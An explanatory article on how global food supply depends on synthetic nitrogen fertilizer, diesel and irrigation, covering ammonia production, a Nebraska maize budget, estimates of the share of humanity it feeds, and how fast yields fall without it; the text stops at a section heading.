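# The dependence of world food production on synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, diesel and powered irrigation

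## What do fertilizer, fuel and pumped water do for a crop?

Grain crops need sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and more than a dozen mineral nutrients. Rain and soil supply some of the water and nutrients. On much of the world's most productive farmland, farmers add factory-made nitrogen fertilizer and irrigate with pumps that run on electricity or diesel. They also use pesticides, bought seed, and diesel for tractors and combine harvesters. Agronomists call anything a farmer brings in to raise a crop an input. They judge an input mainly by its effect on yield, the amount of crop harvested per unit of land, usually measured in tonnes per hectare.

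Farmers buy far more nitrogen than any other nutrient. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports in its *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) that the world used 104 million tonnes of nitrogen, 46 million of phosphorus and 37 million of potassium in 2018. *Fertilizers* (Ritchie, Roser and Rosado, 2022) estimates that just under half of the people alive today depend on synthetic fertilizer.

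### Why crops run short of nitrogen

Every amino acid, and therefore every protein, contains nitrogen, as do DNA and chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light. Most of the nitrogen in a leaf is used in photosynthesis. About 75% of it is in the chloroplasts, according to *Does Chloroplast Size Influence Photosynthetic Nitrogen Use Efficiency?*, and about 27% of that share, or about a fifth of the leaf's nitrogen, is in Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide from the air.

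A plant without enough nitrogen turns yellow, photosynthesizes less and sets less grain. In one wheat experiment, reported in *Impacts of Nitrogen Deficiency on Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.) Grain*, the unfertilized crop was shorter, with fewer ears per hectare and fewer grains per ear. It yielded 19.3% less than the fertilized crop, and the protein content of its grain was 18.6% lower. The loss elsewhere depends heavily on how much nitrogen the crop gets without fertilizer, from soil organic matter, rain, dust and bacteria.

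Crops can run short of nitrogen even though it makes up 78% of the air, because most plants cannot break the triple bond between the two atoms in a nitrogen gas molecule. Their roots take up ammonium and nitrate, compounds that form after something else has broken that bond. Chemists call the conversion of nitrogen gas into such compounds fixation.

Bacteria do most nitrogen fixation in nature. *A global dataset of terrestrial biological nitrogen fixation* (Reis Ely, Perakis and colleagues, 2025) describes fixation as the work of certain microbes that have the enzyme nitrogenase. Some live freely in soil, leaf litter and dead wood, while others live in partnership with plants, mainly legumes such as beans, peanuts and clover, which house them in root nodules. The plant gives the bacteria carbon compounds and the low-oxygen chamber that nitrogenase needs, in exchange for fixed nitrogen. Wheat,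 rice and maize mostly cannot form such partnerships, though *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* mentions an indigenous Mexican maize as an exception.

According to the IEA, roughly 34% of the world's annual nitrogen fixation happens in the ocean, 29% in fertilizer factories, 15% through bacteria on farms, 14% through bacteria in natural ecosystems on land, 7% in engines and furnaces, and 1% through lightning. The two figures for bacteria on land now look out of proportion. *Global terrestrial nitrogen fixation and its modification by agriculture* (2025) puts fixation at 65 million tonnes a year in natural ecosystems on land and 56 million in croplands and cultivated pastures. Earlier estimates for natural land were too high because researchers had measured fixation where nitrogen-fixing organisms were 17 times more common than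 average. Hungate (2026) reports in *Phantom sinks and missing pollution* that climate models, by contrast, missed about 46 million tonnes of farm fixation a year.

Bacteria on farms fix a little over half as much nitrogen as farmers apply in synthetic fertilizer, but not all of it is available to cereals. Soybeans fix about 16 million tonnes, 77% of the total for cultivated legumes in *Nitrogen Use Efficiency in Agriculture*, and only a portion of that stays in the field after the harvest. Growing a legume and digging it into the soil can add over 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare for the next cereal crop, but this takes growing time and often land.

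Manure supplies about a quarter as much nitrogen as mineral fertilizer, but it recycles nitrogen from animal feed rather than adding new nitrogen. Where farmers grew the feed with synthetic fertilizer, some of the nitrogen in the manure originally came from a factory.

### From natural gas to urea

All synthetic nitrogen fertilizer starts from ammonia, which factories make by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen in the Haber-Bosch process. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in the laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch brought it to industrial scale in 1913. Producing the hydrogen takes most of the work and energy.

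In a typical gas-based plant the operator first strips sulphur out of the natural gas, which is mostly methane, and then reacts it with steam:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

This reaction absorbs heat, so the plant burns more gas to drive it. Air enters at this stage too. Its oxygen reacts with methane and leaves the nitrogen behind. A second reaction with steam gets more hydrogen out of the carbon monoxide:

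CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

The plant then washes out the carbon dioxide and converts the last traces of carbon oxides back to methane, since they would damage the catalyst in the final step:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

That last reaction runs over an iron catalyst, typically at 400–650°C and 100–400 times atmospheric pressure. It gives off heat, which largely maintains its temperature. Only part of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant condenses the ammonia out and recirculates the rest until it has used more than 98% of the hydrogen.

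Coal can replace the gas. The plant heats it with oxygen and steam to make a similar mixture, cleans that, and continues as before. In 2020, 72% of the world's ammonia came from natural gas and 26% from coal, nearly all of the latter in China. A third way is to split water with electricity. Until the 1960s two hydropower plants in Norway made a considerable part of Europe's fertilizer like this, so fossil fuel is not chemically necessary, but by 2021 IEA knew of only one such hydropower plant still running, a small one in Peru. The energy needs of the three routes, with the best available technology, are these:

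| Gigajoules per tonne of ammonia | Raw material | Fuel | Electricity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gas | 21.0 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 32.4 |
| Coal | 18.6 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 37.4 |
| Splitting water | 0 | 0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Real plants use more energy, with a world average of 46 gigajoules in 2020. In the gas route, about two-thirds of the gas is raw material that supplies hydrogen for the product, so a more efficient furnace cannot reduce the amount needed for that purpose.

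Electricity makes up only about 1% of the energy used in a gas-based ammonia plant, some 80 kilowatt-hours per tonne, but it runs the carbon dioxide removal and the ammonia synthesis. A plant that loses its electricity supply has to stop unless it can generate its own from surplus steam.

Farmers apply very little ammonia directly. Over half of it goes to make urea, a solid that is 46% nitrogen by weight and safer to store and ship:

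2NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O

Urea plants usually stand next to ammonia plants because they use the carbon dioxide that ammonia production gives off. The reaction uses about 0.57 tonnes of ammonia and 0.73 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of urea. At that rate, the 177 million tonnes of urea the world made in 2019 took 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which matches the IEA's figure. An ammonia plant that gets its hydrogen by splitting water doesn't produce carbon dioxide, so urea makers would have to bring it in from elsewhere.

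The other main branch turns some of the ammonia into nitric acid, then combines the acid with more ammonia to make ammonium nitrate, which is 34% nitrogen. Urea and ammonium nitrate dissolved in water make a liquid fertilizer that farmers can apply through sprinklers.

### One hectare of maize through a season

In Nebraska, in the dry middle of the United States, the state university publishes budgets showing what a farmer should expect to spend on each operation, so the inputs can be followed one after another. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *2026 UNL #036 Corn, Irrigated-Diesel Pivot, Conv Till, Continuous* covers maize that follows maize on the same land. A diesel pump lifts the water from a well, and a pivot, a long sprinkler arm that turns about a fixed point, spreads it. The expected yield is 235 bushels per acre, or about 14.8 tonnes per hectare.

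The budget gives fuel in dollars. McClure (2025), in *2026 Nebraska Crop Budgets*, assumes diesel at $2.70 a gallon plus 15% for lubricants, so the litres follow by division:

| Operation | Diesel, litres per hectare | What else the crop gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking up the soil before planting | 15 | |
| Planting | 6 | about 80,000 seeds, a little starter fertilizer |
| Spraying and weeding | 9 | herbicide |
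| Pumping through the summer | 230 | water, and 230 kg of nitrogen dissolved in it |
| Harvesting and carting to the field edge | 17 | |

The pump burns about five times as much diesel as all the farmer's machines combined. It needs this much because one millimetre of water on a hectare weighs ten tonnes, and the pump here must raise it 38 metres and then pressurize it, which takes about as much energy as lifting it another 25 metres. The figures in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *2026 UNL #030 Corn, Irrigated-Electric Pivot, No Till, Continuous* imply that an electric pump would instead use about 600 to 700 kilowatt-hours per hectare. Neither count includes the contractor's truck that hauls the grain away.

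Making the 230 kg of nitrogen for this hectare also uses energy off the farm. It requires about 280 kg of ammonia, which takes between 9 gigajoules (in the best gas plant) and 13 gigajoules (at the world average) to produce. That is about as much energy as all the pumping and driving use, since the 275 litres of diesel contain about 10 gigajoules.

When each input arrives matters as much as how much of it does. Agronomists date a maize plant by its leaves: V6 is the stage with six fully opened leaves. MSU Extension's *Nitrogen accumluation by corn*, from Michigan State University's advisory service, gives the share of its nitrogen that the crop has taken up by each stage: 5% at V6, 10% at V8, 30% at V12, 60% at V18, 67% when the silks appear and 97% when the grain is nearly ripe. Well over half goes in between V8 and silking, a matter of weeks. (A summary in AgWeb's *Is Your Corn Sidedress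 Strategy Ready For The V10 Surge?* makes the rush steeper still, with about 70% between V10 and V14. The two disagree on the slope and not on the season.)

The small early share of nitrogen also matters. Many hybrids adjust the potential size of the ear between V5 and V8, and AgWeb's *Want to Boost Corn Yields?* warns that a plant seriously short of nitrogen at that stage may reduce it. Nitrogen that arrives in July cannot restore the lost potential. Tasselling to silking is generally the last stage at which an application is worth the money. Fertilizer that reaches the farm in August is too late for this year's maize, but the farmer can keep it for next year's.

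Machines and pumps also deliver the nitrogen. Nebraska Extension (2024) advises growers of irrigated maize to apply most of it during the season, through the irrigation system or with an applicator tall enough to clear the crop. The budget above sends nearly all of it through the pivot, so a farmer whose pump stops in June loses both the water and most of the nitrogen. CropWatch's *Using Fertigation for Efficient Nitrogen Application*, from the same university, cautions against relying on the pivot alone, because the crop may take up as much as half its nitrogen before it needs irrigation. Weather alone can disrupt the schedule. In the wet summer of 2010, CropWatch's *Meeting the Nitrogen Challenge in Corn* (2010) reported fields where rain had kept applicators out or washed away the spring nitrogen. It also listed nitrogen that was meant to go out with the irrigation water as a problem,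 presumably because nobody had reason to irrigate.

Planting and harvest also have to happen at certain times. If maize is planted too late, the autumn frost comes before it ripens, and ripe grain that isn't cut falls or rots. Because of this crop calendar, the same interruption does very different damage in different months. A Nebraska maize grower would lose almost nothing from two weeks without diesel in January, but could lose a large part of the crop if the same thing happened in a dry July.

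McClure lists 245 bushels per acre for one irrigated, untilled maize crop and 135 for a comparable crop on rain alone, 45% less. These are planning figures for farmers who know in advance whether they will irrigate. A farmer who sows and fertilizes for 245 bushels and then loses the pump may harvest less than 135.

One also cannot add up the losses from different inputs. IEA cites the law of the minimum, the rule that the scarcest requirement sets the yield. Suppose a lack of nitrogen alone would cut a crop to 60% of normal and a lack of water alone would cut it to 55%. Under a strict law of the minimum, losing both leaves 55%. If the two effects multiply, losing both leaves 33%. Subtracting both losses from 100% would leave 15%, which neither rule supports.

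### Yield, production and food supply

Yield is the amount harvested per unit of area, so total production is yield multiplied by the area harvested, and the two can change by different amounts. If yields fall by 20% and farmers plough up 10% more land, production falls by 12%. A fuel shortage can reduce production more than yield, because yield figures taken from harvested land leave out the fields that nobody planted. Farmers who can work only half their land will choose the best half, so the average yield may hold steady or even rise while production drops by nearly half.

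Food supply is the food available for people to eat. It equals production plus imports and withdrawals from storage, minus exports, seed, animal feed, industrial uses such as fuel ethanol, and waste. For maize, the difference between production and food supply is very large, since most of the American crop goes to animal feed or ethanol. If a country loses a fifth of its harvest but slaughters part of its herds and uses the feed grain as food, its food supply can fall by less than a fifth. People in cities can also go hungry while grain sits in barns, if the trucks and mills have stopped.

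Yields measured in tonnes also leave out any loss of quality. In the wheat experiment, yield fell by 19.3% and the protein content of the grain by 18.6%. If the 18.6% refers to protein as a share of the grain, the protein harvested from each hectare fell by about 34%.

### A price rise, a shortage and a halt

When fertilizer prices rise, a farmer who can pay still gets it. In the Nebraska budget, fertilizer accounts for 28% of operating costs, and doubling its price would add about 75 cents to a bushel that costs $5.17 to produce. That is a painful expense, but it need not change the harvest much. In 2026, Nebraska farmers expected to plant 10.3 million acres of maize although their spending had risen 26%, according to the Alliance Times-Herald's *Nebraska Corn Farmers Investment Continues to Increase with Higher Input Prices* (2026).

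Farmers do trim their rates when prices rise. In textbook terms a farmer adds nitrogen until the last kilogram only just pays for itself, that is, until

price of grain × extra grain from one more kilogram of nitrogen = price of that kilogram.

At high application rates, each extra kilogram of nitrogen fertilizer adds little grain because the crop already has most of the nitrogen it can use. A modest cut from those rates therefore reduces yield only slightly.

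In a partial shortage, some farmers cannot afford fertilizer or cannot get it at all, and the harvest depends on which farmers go without. Iran's restrictions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 threatened a route that had carried up to 30% of the world's fertilizer trade in 2024. The share of world production is smaller. Only about 28% of urea is traded internationally, so 30% of the urea trade would be about 8% of the urea the world makes. *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026) names the import-dependent countries of Africa and South Asia as the most exposed.

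In a total halt, farmers can buy no nitrogen fertilizer once stocks run out. Every farmer loses the first kilograms, which raise yield the most, as well as the last ones, which add little, and the crop has only the nitrogen that the soil supplies. The yield lost per kilogram is therefore much greater than after a price rise, so scaling up the losses from a year of high prices would understate the damage.

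## How many people does synthetic nitrogen feed?

Most published estimates of the share of humanity fed by synthetic nitrogen fall between 40% and 50%, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). Nobody can count these people directly, so researchers either compare today's harvests with those from before synthetic nitrogen or trace the nitrogen in food back to its sources. Both methods rely on assumptions that considerably affect the estimate.

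### The 48% estimate

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) gives the most familiar estimate, that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Later writers often repeat the 48% without recalculating it, so its frequent appearance is weak evidence that it is right. One example is the University of Cambridge press release *Carbon emissions from fertilisers could be reduced by as much as 80%*.

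Erisman and colleagues estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Better crop varieties, machines and other changes would have brought some of that increase anyway. The calculation assumes that, without extra nitrogen, those changes would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. The paper prints no formula, but applying the 20% to the whole century nearly reproduces its result:

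1 − (1.9 × 1.2) ÷ 4.3 = 47%

Here 1.9 × 1.2, or about 2.3, is the number of people a hectare would support today without synthetic nitrogen. The 20% is an assumption, and the paper does not derive it. Changing it alone gives:

| Assumed gain from everything except nitrogen | People per hectare without synthetic nitrogen | Share of humanity that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.9 | 56% |
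| 20% | 2.3 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.9 | 34% |
| 100% | 3.8 | 12% |

It is hard to say which row is right, because nitrogen and the other improvements work together. In an invented example, an old wheat variety yields 1 tonne per hectare without fertilizer and 1.5 tonnes with it, while a modern variety yields 1.2 tonnes without and 3 tonnes with. A farmer who has both loses 60% of the harvest by giving up the fertilizer and 50% by giving up the modern variety. These losses add to 110%, so they can't be shares of a single total. A low figure like 20% makes sense if modern varieties do little without nitrogen. Norman Borlaug, who bred the short-stemmed wheats of the 1960s, took a similar view, comparing the new varieties to a catalyst and chemical fertilizer to the fuel.

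Erisman and colleagues also cite an independent analysis that, in their words, attributed 30–50% of the increase in crop yields to mineral nitrogen. Taken literally, this implies a share much smaller than 48%. The number of people fed per hectare rose by 2.4, from 1.9 to 4.3, and 30–50% of that increase is 0.7 to 1.2 people, or 17–28% of the people a hectare now supports. The analysis supports the 48% figure only if the 30–50% refers to the whole yield rather than the increase.

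### Tracing the nitrogen

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and food, had earlier arrived at about 40% with a nitrogen budget. This method multiplies the share of crops' nitrogen that comes from factories by the share of people's protein that comes from crops, to get the share of dietary protein that depends on synthetic nitrogen.

Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and Food Production*, gives figures for the mid-1990s. The world's cropland received about 170 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Synthetic fertilizer supplied 78 million tonnes and bacteria 33 million, and the rest came from manure, crop residues, the air, irrigation water and seed. The factory share was thus 78 ÷ 170, or 46%. (Smil gives a range of 44–51%, because the other flows are hard to measure.) The food that reached consumers contained about 25 million tonnes of nitrogen. Some 21 million of that, or 84%, came from crops,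 either directly or through animals that had eaten them. Pasture and fish supplied the remainder. So:

0.46 × 0.84 = 39%

With 6 billion people alive in 2000, that is equivalent to the protein eaten by about 2.3 billion people. This figure expresses a share of the food supply as a number of people. Nearly everyone eats some nitrogen from synthetic fertilizer, though a person in eastern China eats far more of it than a herder in the Sahel.

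In this budget, a kilogram of nitrogen counts as equally useful whatever its source. But in field studies that Smil cites, rice, maize and wheat took up well under half of the fertilizer nitrogen, and Asian rice as little as 30%, while crops took up about half of the nitrogen from all sources combined. If crops took up 40% of the fertilizer nitrogen, 31 of the 85 million tonnes of nitrogen in that year's crops came from factories, and synthetic nitrogen's share of dietary protein drops to 31%. That is probably too low, because some of the fertilizer a crop doesn't take up stays in the soil and feeds a later one.

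Tracing recycled nitrogen to its source raises the factory share, because the nitrogen in manure also came from a factory or from bacteria, some harvests earlier. *Nitrogen in the Food System* (2024), from the food research platform TABLE, points out that newly fixed nitrogen has to replace whatever farms lose. If recycled nitrogen has the same mix of origins as new nitrogen, the factory share is 78 ÷ (78 + 33), or 70%.

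| How to count the nitrogen | Factory share of crop nitrogen | Share of dietary protein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sources count equally | 46% | 39% |
| Crops take up only 40% of fertilizer | 37% | 31% |
| Manure and residues traced to their origin | 70% | 59% |

The figure in the last row is somewhat too high because it omits the nitrogen oxides from engines and lightning that fall on fields. It is still the most relevant figure for a long halt. Our World in Data notes that today's large supply of manure exists only because synthetic nitrogen grew the feed. Without new fertilizer, manure would contain less nitrogen each year, and fewer animals would produce it.

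Smil checked the 40% against history. In 1900, when farmers used almost no nitrogen fertilizer, 850 million hectares supported 1.625 billion people. The same methods on the 1,500 million hectares of the 1990s would have fed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fisheries included. If everyone had eaten the average diet of the 1990s, which had more meat, the number would have fallen to 2.4 billion. Between 47% and 60% of the world's 6 billion people would therefore have had no food. This range is above 40% partly because the calculation also removes every other improvement since 1900.

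Smil's estimate of 1,625 million people on 850 million hectares works out to 1.9 people per hectare, the same figure Erisman and colleagues start from. The agreement between these two famous estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Newer calculations give similar figures. Rosa and Gabrielli estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds 3.8 billion people, half the world's population, according to Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security*. Measured by protein, 1.07 billion people eat food that depends on imported fertilizer, the same research found, according to Rural 21. Another 710 million depend on fertilizer that their own countries make from imported gas. Smil's method also gives a slightly higher answer with newer data. TABLE reports that synthetic nitrogen has supplied more than half of cropland's nitrogen since about 1980,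 and half of 84% is 42%.

A reasonable estimate is that 40–50% of the present food supply depends on synthetic nitrogen. The evidence does not support a figure as precise as 48%.

### Would half of humanity starve without it?

Losing 40–50% of the food supply would starve 40–50% of people only if everyone now ate just enough, and if some people still got all the food they needed while the rest got none.

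People on average eat more than they need. TABLE puts the world's protein supply at 85 grams per person per day, up from 61 grams in 1961, while the safe minimum is between 42 and 68 grams depending on a country's average body weight. *Nitrogen* (2021), from the French research institute INRAE, compares average consumption of 2,890 kilocalories a day with a need of about 2,200. If both protein and energy fell by 40%, an equal share would be 51 grams of protein, which might be just enough, and about 1,730 kilocalories, which would be a fifth too low. Even perfect rationing would therefore leave everyone hungry unless people used their crops differently.

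The biggest change people could make is to eat more crops directly instead of feeding them to animals. Of the 53 million tonnes of nitrogen in the food and feed crops of the mid-1990s, animals ate 33 million and returned only about 5 million as meat, eggs and milk. People get about 70% of the nitrogen in crops they eat directly, so they could replace those 5 million tonnes by eating feed crops containing about 7 million tonnes of nitrogen, a little over a fifth of what the animals ate. Not all feed is fit for people, and plant protein is generally harder to digest, but there is far more feed than people would need for this. The calculation doesn't cover whether anyone could redirect the grain quickly enough in an emergency.

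Rich countries could also use less nitrogen fertilizer. In the 1990s they used about 35% of the world's supply, and Smil judged that they could cut this by half or even two-thirds and still feed their own people adequately. That would reduce world use by 17–23%. But they would do it partly by exporting less. American farm exports then contained about a third of the nitrogen in the country's harvest, and people abroad ate them or ate animals raised on them.

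Much of the fertilizer never reaches a crop. In 2005 the world's farms used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, while the crops, meat and dairy products that people ate contained 17 million, according to Erisman and colleagues. Some of this loss is avoidable. American maize growers harvested 42 kg of grain per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen in 1980 and 57 kg in 2000. Better practice lets a farmer grow the same crop with less fertilizer, which helps in a shortage but not when the farmer has none.

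Food waste is harder to estimate. The UN Environment Programme estimated that people threw away 17% of the food supplied to consumers in 2019, but TABLE notes that this includes peel, bones and other inedible parts. Eliminating all of this waste would offset less than half of a 40% loss.

These reserves are unevenly spread, which is the main argument on the other side. Smil concluded that for at least a third of humanity, nitrogen fertilizer makes the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet. In China, for example, farmers in the early 20th century applied about 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare from manure, other wastes and legumes, and each hectare supported about 5.5 people who ate almost no meat. By around 2000 they applied nearly 200 kg of synthetic nitrogen, and each hectare supported more than 10 people. Giving up meat would not have closed that gap. In the most intensively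 farmed coastal provinces, synthetic fertilizer supplied about 80% of the nitrogen reaching the fields, compared with 45% in the United States.

So the death toll could be well below half the world's population if governments shared out food and feed, and it could be very high in particular countries even if the world as a whole had enough. The 48% figure measures dependence under present diets, so it is little help in predicting how people would respond or how many would die.

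### Could farmers manage without it, given time?

Legumes, the obvious replacement for synthetic nitrogen, probably could not have replaced the Haber-Bosch process, according to Our World in Data, because farmers in 19th-century western Europe harvested less than half as much from legumes as from staple cereals, and people tend to eat fewer beans as they get richer. Soybeans can even reduce the nitrogen in a field. High-yielding American soybean crops remove up to 80 kg more nitrogen per hectare than they leave behind, according to Smil. Legumes that farmers dig into the soil leave more nitrogen there, but they take up land.

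Sewage is the largest source of nitrogen that farmers hardly use. Human waste contains a quarter to a third as much nitrogen as the world's synthetic fertilizer, but nearly all of it is lost. TABLE warns that recovering it would take enormous investment, because modern sewage works are built to turn the nitrogen back into gas.

Researchers use models to estimate whether legumes, manure and sewage could together feed the world, and most of these models simulate organic farming, which bans synthetic nitrogen. Muller and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies for feeding the world more sustainably with organic agriculture*, found that organic farming could feed the world if people wasted less food and grew less feed on arable land, although they called the nitrogen supply "challenging". Barbieri (2018), in *Can the availability of mineral nutrient be an obstacle to the development*, thinks such studies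 are too optimistic because they take their yields from today's organic farms. These farms are few and can often get nitrogen, for instance as manure, from the conventional farms around them, which they could not do if every farm were organic.

Barbieri therefore built a model that has to find the nitrogen. It divides the world into squares about 10 km across and adds up what each square's cropland gets from manure, crop residues, bacteria and the air. If the supply falls short, the yield falls in proportion:

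yield = highest organic yield × nitrogen supplied ÷ nitrogen needed for that yield

A square can't import nitrogen from its neighbours. Animals supply manure but also eat grain, so the model calculates the number and kind of animals in each square that would produce the most food overall.

Farming the whole world organically cuts the energy in crops by 57% and the food available to people by 36%, according to *Nitrogen availability is likely to challenge organic farming production*, a 2020 conference paper on the model by Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues. They attribute 77% of the drop in crops to the lack of nitrogen, which alone therefore cuts crop energy by about 44%. The rest comes from causes such as pests and a different mix of crops. Food falls less than crops do because the model keeps grazing animals but nearly eliminates pigs and poultry, so a smaller share of crops goes to feed.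 In the thesis version, that share drops from 40% to 11%, excluding fodder crops such as clover.

If farmers in an organic world kept today's herds, the animals would need more feed than all the world's cropland produced. Without any livestock, the world would have 38% less food than in the organic world with livestock, because cattle and sheep eat grass that people can't, and their manure carries nitrogen from pasture to cropland.

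The thesis also tests ways to reduce the shortfall, but none eliminates it. Food production initially falls 34% short of consumption. If everyone ate 2,200 kilocalories a day, the gap would be 28%. Less waste brings it to about 21%, and nitrogen from existing sewage plants brings it to 16%. INRAE reports a more hopeful result for a partial change: at least 60% of cropland could go organic if farmers reorganized their livestock, people ate closer to what they need, and food waste fell by half.

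The model probably overstates these losses because it assumes that yields rise in a straight line with nitrogen. Barbieri notes that the first kilograms usually raise yields more than that, so crops that get only a little nitrogen may do better than the model predicts. Letting farmers move nitrogen between squares would also reduce the losses. The thesis estimates that the surplus nitrogen in some places could grow enough wheat to raise food production by about 8%.

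A second model, in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use* (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, 2023), gives a much wider range. It estimates that today's farmland could feed 8 to 20 billion people with unlimited industrial nitrogen and 3 to 14 billion without any. With current diets, no additional legumes and no increase in the recycling of human waste, the limit without industrial nitrogen is about 5 billion at today's efficiency. That would leave a world of 8 billion with about 38% too little food, which is close to Barbieri's result. If farmers used nitrogen much more efficiently, the limit would rise to 7.5 billion.

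"Much better" means that crops take up 70% of the nitrogen they receive, up from 44% now, and that farmers return 80% of the recoverable manure nitrogen to cropland, up from 35%. The higher uptake is what the best-performing countries achieve. It has such a large effect because nitrogen that is not lost goes round again. Suppose crops capture a share u of the nitrogen they get, and 40% of what they capture comes back as manure. One kilogram of new nitrogen then puts this much into harvests over the years:

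u + u(0.4u) + u(0.4u)² + … = u ÷ (1 − 0.4u)

This comes to 0.53 kg at 44% uptake and 0.97 kg at 70%, so raising uptake by about 60% raises the harvest by about 80%. Without fertilizer, the efficiency of uptake therefore determines how much food there is. Where fertilizer is plentiful, farmers can make up for low uptake by buying more, so efficiency affects pollution and cost far more than yield.

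Feeding 14 billion people, the upper end of the range, would also require cutting the share of animal protein in diets from 35% to about 20% and increasing bacterial fixation from 70 to 100 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Farmers would get the extra nitrogen from clover and similar crops in their rotations, on fallow land and in pastures. As in Barbieri's model, removing animals altogether lowers the limit, in this case from 13.9 to 6.6 billion. All these numbers are ceilings that could be reached only if food went exactly where people need it.

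The two models differ mainly on how well farmers could learn to manage nitrogen. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui show that feeding everyone now alive without synthetic nitrogen is physically possible, but Barbieri shows that farming as currently practiced could not do it. TABLE takes a position between them. It judges that the world could very likely feed 10 billion people without synthetic nitrogen or new farmland if they ate less meat, but calls the same experiment with unchanged diets "frightening".

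### Never having it, phasing it out and losing it overnight

The estimates by Smil and by Erisman and colleagues come closest to describing a world where people had never invented the Haber-Bosch process. Erisman and colleagues credit nitrogen fertilizer with about 4 billion births since 1908, 42% of the total. Without it, most of those people would never have been born, rather than have died of hunger. The number of missing births is uncertain, because people might have ploughed more land, grown more clover or found another way to fix nitrogen.

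In a planned phase-out, the people to be fed are already alive, but they have years to adapt. Farmers can multiply legume seed and move cattle back to the grain regions while cities rebuild their sewers. The models of Barbieri and of Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui describe the new balance at the end of that process and leave out the transition.

If synthetic nitrogen were lost suddenly, eight billion people would have to live off farms designed for it. The grain regions have few cattle to supply manure, nobody has stored enough clover seed, and the pigs and chickens would still need feeding. This combination of herds and fields could not be sustained in Barbieri's model, so farmers would have to slaughter many of the animals. But people would start with stored grain, the animals themselves as food, and nitrogen left in the soil by earlier fertilizer and manure, none of which a settled system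 can count on. The first harvest could therefore be better than the models' 36–38% shortfall suggests, and later ones worse. How much better depends mainly on the soil, which can feed a fair crop for several years in some fields and barely one year in others.

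## How fast do yields fall when nitrogen fertilizer stops?

Well-fertilized English wheat yields about 9.1 tonnes per hectare. Plots in ordinary commercial fields yielded 5.0 tonnes in the first year after researchers withheld nitrogen, a loss of 45%. A strip of Broadbalk, a field in south-east England, has had no nitrogen fertilizer since 1852 and yields 1.7 tonnes of wheat, a loss of 81%. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* (Van Grinsven, Ebanyat and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to distinguish the first-year response, which is how yield changes in the first season after the nitrogen rate changes, from the long-term response, which is how yield depends on the rate once the soil has adjusted.

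Both sets of plots reach the same maximum yield when they get enough nitrogen, so the gap between 5.0 and 1.7 tonnes comes mostly from how much nitrogen the soil supplies. But the two sets are in different fields, and the figures show only the start and end of the decline, not how long it takes.

### Where the first unfertilized crop gets its nitrogen

Some fertilizer nitrogen escapes to the air or washes away, and some stays in the field as unused nitrate or in roots, stubble and microbes. Other microbes later break down this organic matter and release ammonium and nitrate, which the next crops can use. A field fertilized for decades therefore has a stock of nitrogen that continues to feed crops after the fertilizer stops, in smaller amounts each year.

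Vonk, Hijbeek and colleagues (2022), in *The legacy effect of synthetic N fertiliser*, measured this stock in nine long-term experiments in Europe and the United States. In such field trials, the same plots get the same treatment every year, ideally for decades. Each experiment had plots with a long history of nitrogen fertilizer, plots with none, and a way to tell the current year's fertilizer from that of earlier years. Some researchers had skipped the nitrogen on a corner of a fertilized plot for one season. Others had applied fertilizer containing a rare heavy form of nitrogen so they could trace it in the crop.

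On average, crops took up 44% of a year's fertilizer nitrogen in the first season and 66% in the long run. Vonk and colleagues estimate the delayed uptake at 24% of the annual fertilizer rate, plus or minus 12 percentage points. A crop still receives that amount in the first year without fertilizer.

It is about large enough to explain the English figures. On the Broadbalk response curve, a yield of 5.0 tonnes out of 9.1 corresponds to about 90 kg of available nitrogen per hectare. Without fertilizer, crops on Broadbalk get an average of only 30 kg, so the commercial fields had about 60 kg more. If their farmers had been applying about 190 kg a year, 24% of that would be 46 kg, and residues of other crops could easily account for the rest.

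The delayed nitrogen runs out quickly at first and then slowly. In an older British calculation that Vonk and colleagues cite, the soil releases 10% of a year's fertilizer in the second year, 3% of the remainder in the third, and 1% in each later year. If a farmer who has always applied 180 kg per hectare stops, the first unfertilized crop gets 18 kg from last year's application, about 5 kg from the one before, and less than 2 kg from each older one. The second crop no longer gets the 18 kg, and the third also loses the 5 kg. After that the supply shrinks by less than 2 kg a year. One would therefore expect yields to drop steeply over two or three harvests and then decline slowly for a long time.

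The estimate is uncertain for any particular field. When researchers withheld nitrogen for one season on Broadbalk, the best of the previously fertilized plots took up 29 kg more nitrogen per hectare than the plot that had never received any. This was 15% of the 192 kg it usually received, well below the 24% average, though weeds made the result hard to interpret. Wheat recovered more nitrogen from earlier fertilizer than maize did, possibly because it grows for longer and has finer, deeper roots.

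The total nitrogen in a soil is a poor guide to how long it will feed a crop. In the three experiments with soil data, the fertilized topsoil held only 10% more nitrogen than the unfertilized topsoil, but crops took up 86% more nitrogen from it. Most soil nitrogen is in compounds that break down very slowly. Fertilizer seems to build up a small part of the stock that breaks down faster, and that part is also the first to be used up.

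### The response curve

Van Grinsven and colleagues combined 25 long-term trials of wheat, maize and barley in Europe, Asia and North America into one curve:

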